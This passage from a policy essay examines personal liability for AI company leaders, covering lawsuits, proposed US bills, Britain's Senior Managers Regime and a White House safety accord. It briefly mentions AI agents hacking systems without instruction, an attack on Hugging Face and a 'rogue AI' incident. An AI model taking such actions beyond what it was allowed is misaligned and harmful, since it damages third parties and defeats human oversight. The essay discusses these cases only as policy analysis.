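Even if the Raines prove that OpenAI hurried, they must link the haste to a death eleven months later. The shortened tests made a difference only if longer ones would have revealed the fault and OpenAI would then have fixed it. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Expert witnesses would have to address whether a few more weeks of testing would have shown this in 2024.

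The case appears to be pending, and no court appears to have ruled on the claim about the launch date. Other cases against Altman are also moving slowly. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit against OpenAI and Altman over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only that the suit could proceed alongside one in the state courts, where a related case had joined about a dozen others, and did not decide whether Altman was at fault.

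Florida's attorney general has also sued both OpenAI and Altman, asking for an order barring the company from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The order, if granted, would mainly affect OpenAI's next model rather than Altman's personal finances. Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

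### What legislators have done and proposed

Existing law is weakest when an AI system does something nobody told it to do. The main federal law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally covers only people who break into a computer intentionally. As Dickinson Wright points out, intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

A California law, AB 316, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the system didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was also at fault.

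In Congress, Josh Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy want to extend the hacking law to the companies behind AI agents, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence. The table is based on the news site MeriTalk's description of the Hawley–Murphy bill and on Sanders and Casar's description of their own bill in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

| Measure | Conduct | Mental state | Who is covered | Consequence | Progress |
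|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (California) | Developing, modifying or using AI that allegedly caused harm | Adds none to existing law | Anyone sued over the harm | Loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Running an agent that causes hacking damage or loss | Knowledge that one is running the agent, plus recklessness about the damage | Those who run agents | Liability under the hacking law, and court orders to stop | Announced 1 October 2026, still a proposal in November |
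| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Failing to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking | Knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack | Those who develop agents | Criminal and civil liability, and court orders to stop | As above |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or breaking a pause on advanced AI | None stated in the sponsors' summary | Any person or company | Up to 20 years in prison for a person, forced dissolution for a company | Introduced September 2026, with little chance of passing |

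The Hawley–Murphy bill's most demanding part is its rule for developers. A developer could commit a crime without knowing that its agent could hack, if it had reason to know. After the attack on Hugging Face, a frontier developer would struggle to claim that it had no reason to suspect this. A lab would probably also make the tugboat owner's argument, defending its safeguards as "reasonable" because its rivals' were no better.

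The rule for operators is less clear. MeriTalk describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly" causes damage, but a program can't be reckless in the way that a person can. In a newspaper article that MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes, Hawley wrote that users would be liable if they deployed agents "in a reckless way". That wording applies recklessness to the user's conduct, which a jury could judge.

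Murphy said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". The existing hacking law already allows up to five years in prison for reckless damage, and Hawley wants higher penalties. But to imprison anyone, prosecutors would still have to show that a particular executive was responsible for the missing safeguards. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't help the Raines or the victims of a model that explained how to make a poison.

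The Sanders bill deals with competition more directly, because it would stop every American developer at once. It would ban any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on other advanced systems until a new federal department sets rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that GPT-4 had probably passed by 2023.

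A law that carries a 20-year prison sentence needs a clearer definition than this. Today's best models already match people on many kinds of written work, so a prosecutor could argue that some of them are superintelligent under the bill, while a developer could point to the tasks they still do badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

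Legislators are trying to shift responsibility to AI developers, but Dickinson Wright reports that one of them, a large AI provider, has rewritten its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a contract may settle whether the provider or the customer bears the cost, but it can't stop a third party that didn't sign it, such as a hospital, from suing the provider.

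### Responsibility assigned in advance

Even successful lawsuits might leave most of the harm unaccounted for because, as Thompson observed, individual faults can add up to far less than the damage. Suppose an AI accident costs $200 billion, and investigators find that one engineer skipped a check, a manager didn't read a report and an executive brought the release forward by two weeks. Each did something wrong, but none of them seems to deserve blame for the full $200 billion.

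Lawsuits also come after the harm. A court can make a company compensate a family, but no company could compensate everyone harmed by the kind of catastrophe some AI executives fear, and there might be no courts left to order it. For risks like that, the law has to penalize carelessness before anybody is hurt.

Thompson's answer to the shortfall is prospective design responsibility, which makes named overseers accountable in advance. Before anyone appoints them, investigators have to separate people's mistakes from faults in the structure they worked in. Adding this duty to an existing executive's job isn't enough. Thompson wants new posts, and admits the irony of solving a problem of many hands by creating more of them.

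The people in these posts must be independent and knowledgeable, so that they can't plead compulsion or ignorance. These requirements conflict because overseers learn most from long experience and from friends inside the organisation, both of which can make them less independent. The METR researchers now working inside Anthropic have the same difficulty, since they will learn things that no outsider could but will also socialise with the people they are assessing.

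Thompson's cases suggest that a regulator is more independent when it doesn't also promote the industry it regulates. The agency that regulated drilling in the Gulf of Mexico also promoted it, and the government later split the agency up. Anthropic's draft bill risks repeating that mistake because it relies on the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote American business.

### How Britain does it for banks

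British bank regulation already works much as Thompson recommends. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which took effect for banks in March 2016 and later expanded to cover insurers and most other financial firms.

Regulators must approve each senior manager before she starts. She has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business she answers for, and the bank must keep a map showing how all the managers' responsibilities fit together. A regulator can act against her if

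1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement,
2. it did so in an area she was responsible for, and
3. she didn't take the steps that a person in her position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

This avoids Thompson's shortfall, because the regulator doesn't have to prove that the manager caused the whole disaster. She answers for neglecting a job she had accepted in writing. Competition is relevant only to the third condition. She could argue that her rivals' speed left her with few reasonable steps to take. The regulator would then have to prove that she could have taken a reasonable step and didn't.

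The penalties include unlimited fines and a ban from the industry. A separate criminal offence carries up to seven years in prison for a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. Prosecutors must prove that she knew the decision might cause the failure and that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of her, and nobody appears to have gone to prison for the offence.

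The case most like an AI release concerns TSB, a British bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018. The system failed, and many customers couldn't reach their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready. He had relied on the supplier's assurances without checking them enough. An AI executive who accepts a team's word that a model is safe without asking how they know is doing something similar.

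Regulators have punished few people under the regime, and several of the cases concern a manager's own misconduct more than a failure to supervise. In the best-known case, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Supporters reply that the regime works mainly by changing what managers do before anything goes wrong. In a 2020 evaluation by one of the regulators, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, though they had reasons to tell their regulator that regulation was working.

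A similar law for AI could require every frontier developer to name one person who answers for tests of dangerous capabilities, another for security and a third for the decision to release a model. OpenAI and Anthropic already give some of these jobs to particular people under their own rules, but a company can rewrite its own rules when a deadline approaches. The law would also cover rivals, so that no firm fell behind by taking the duty seriously. None of these people could answer for the pace that all the firms set together. The regulator would have to answer for that, through named officials of its own.

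### The White House accord

The United States has chosen a much weaker approach. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing an accord that calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it morally binding. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

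The accord resembles the British regime in some ways but lacks the legal duty that makes that regime work. A regulator can fine or ban a British senior manager who neglects her responsibilities, but a director who neglects her work on an AI safety committee doesn't break any law by breaching the accord. Committee members can also hide behind a collective decision, as the British bankers did, unless the minutes record who argued for what.

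Still, a safety committee can have legal effects its members may not expect. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed Boeing's shareholders to sue its directors over the 737 Max, which Boeing had developed in a hurry to compete with Airbus. Two of the planes had crashed, killing 346 people. One reason for the ruling was that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for discussing it. Directors of AI companies who set up a safety committee avoid that charge, but they also create a record of every warning that reached them. If a company advertises its audits and then doesn't carry them out, regulators might treat the advertising as deceptive.

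An outside auditor that the lab chooses and pays would have the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. Anthropic's draft bill would let a lab pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't affect their independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. That condition would be hard to check. Thompson prefers a proposal that the Senate adopted after the financial crisis but Congress dropped from the final law. Banks would still have paid for ratings, but an independent board would have chosen the agency. The same arrangement would work well for AI auditors, because a lab couldn't dismiss one for finding too many problems.

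### Would it make things worse?

Giorgos Tsetis, an investor in Anthropic and xAI who co-founded a hair-growth supplement company, argues from experience for personal liability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He writes that legal responsibility kept him awake at night, and that this was a good thing. He had a checklist of what to test, but being personally liable made him worry about what it left out. He would punish leaders who release systems they know pose serious risks, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, but he wouldn't punish every failure.

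One man's account of his own good conduct is weak evidence. One way personal liability could go wrong is that a company might give the dangerous responsibility to somebody with an impressive title and little power. In the TSB case, regulators fined Abarca but not the chief executive or the rest of the board. The remedy is to assign legal responsibility to the people with real authority, as the rule in *Park* does. The British regime also gives every chief executive their own statement of responsibilities, so they can't delegate everything. If an AI law put the duty on whoever could stop a release, a company couldn't protect senior people by naming a junior employee on a form.

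Concealment is a more serious worry. People who fear prison write less down, ask fewer awkward questions and let their lawyers edit incident reports. That would be harmful in AI, where other labs need to learn from each failure. At the Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter of METR asked companies to tell the public more about incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on that attack and now cites it in its defense against a lawsuit over its agents' hacking. If disclosure brought only lawsuits, other companies would publish less.

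American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a lab that reported a dangerous failure within days, and raise it sharply for an executive who hid one. People would still be tempted to hide the worst failures, so inspectors and protected whistleblowers would still be necessary.

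Some executives might become too cautious. An executive who faces prison if a model does harm, but gets little of the benefit if it helps to cure a disease, has a reason to delay useful models as well as dangerous ones. Patients would then wait longer for treatments. However, a duty to take reasonable steps is much less frightening than a duty to prevent all harm, and today's incentives mostly encourage too little caution. As Tsetis points out, AI leaders can make billions from decisions that put other people at risk.

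Modest fines wouldn't change that. Suppose an executive would gain $20 million by releasing a model on time, and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught if she skips a test to do it. A fine would have to exceed $200 million to make skipping the test a bad bet, and Abarca's was a tiny fraction of that. Insurance can weaken the deterrent further. Boeing's directors settled their case for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid. British regulators forbid firms to insure anyone against the regulators' fines, and an AI law would need a similar rule. A ban from the industry may work better than a fine, because executives can't insure themselves against losing their careers.

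Firms could also move abroad, or lose to foreign rivals that face no such law. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argued that an earlier Hawley bill, which would have let people sue AI developers for carelessly made products, would set back American AI. In July 2025 the British government and its regulators proposed halving the burden of the Senior Managers Regime, partly to make London more competitive.

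But Britain had run the regime for nine years by then, and London was still one of the world's largest financial centres. A law can also apply to all companies that sell their models in a country, wherever they are based, so an American lab would gain little by moving unless it gave up its American customers. It would also have to move its data centres and persuade its researchers to emigrate.

Chinese labs are therefore a bigger problem than a lab moving its head office, because no American law can bind Chinese labs while they work and sell at home. Sanders compares the task of restraining them to Ronald Reagan's negotiation of a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. Without such an agreement, a strict American law would give Chinese labs some advantage, and its size would depend on what the law demanded. A 20-year sentence for building superintelligence would stop American labs while their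 Chinese rivals carried on, but a rule that someone must sign for the safety tests might delay them by a few weeks.
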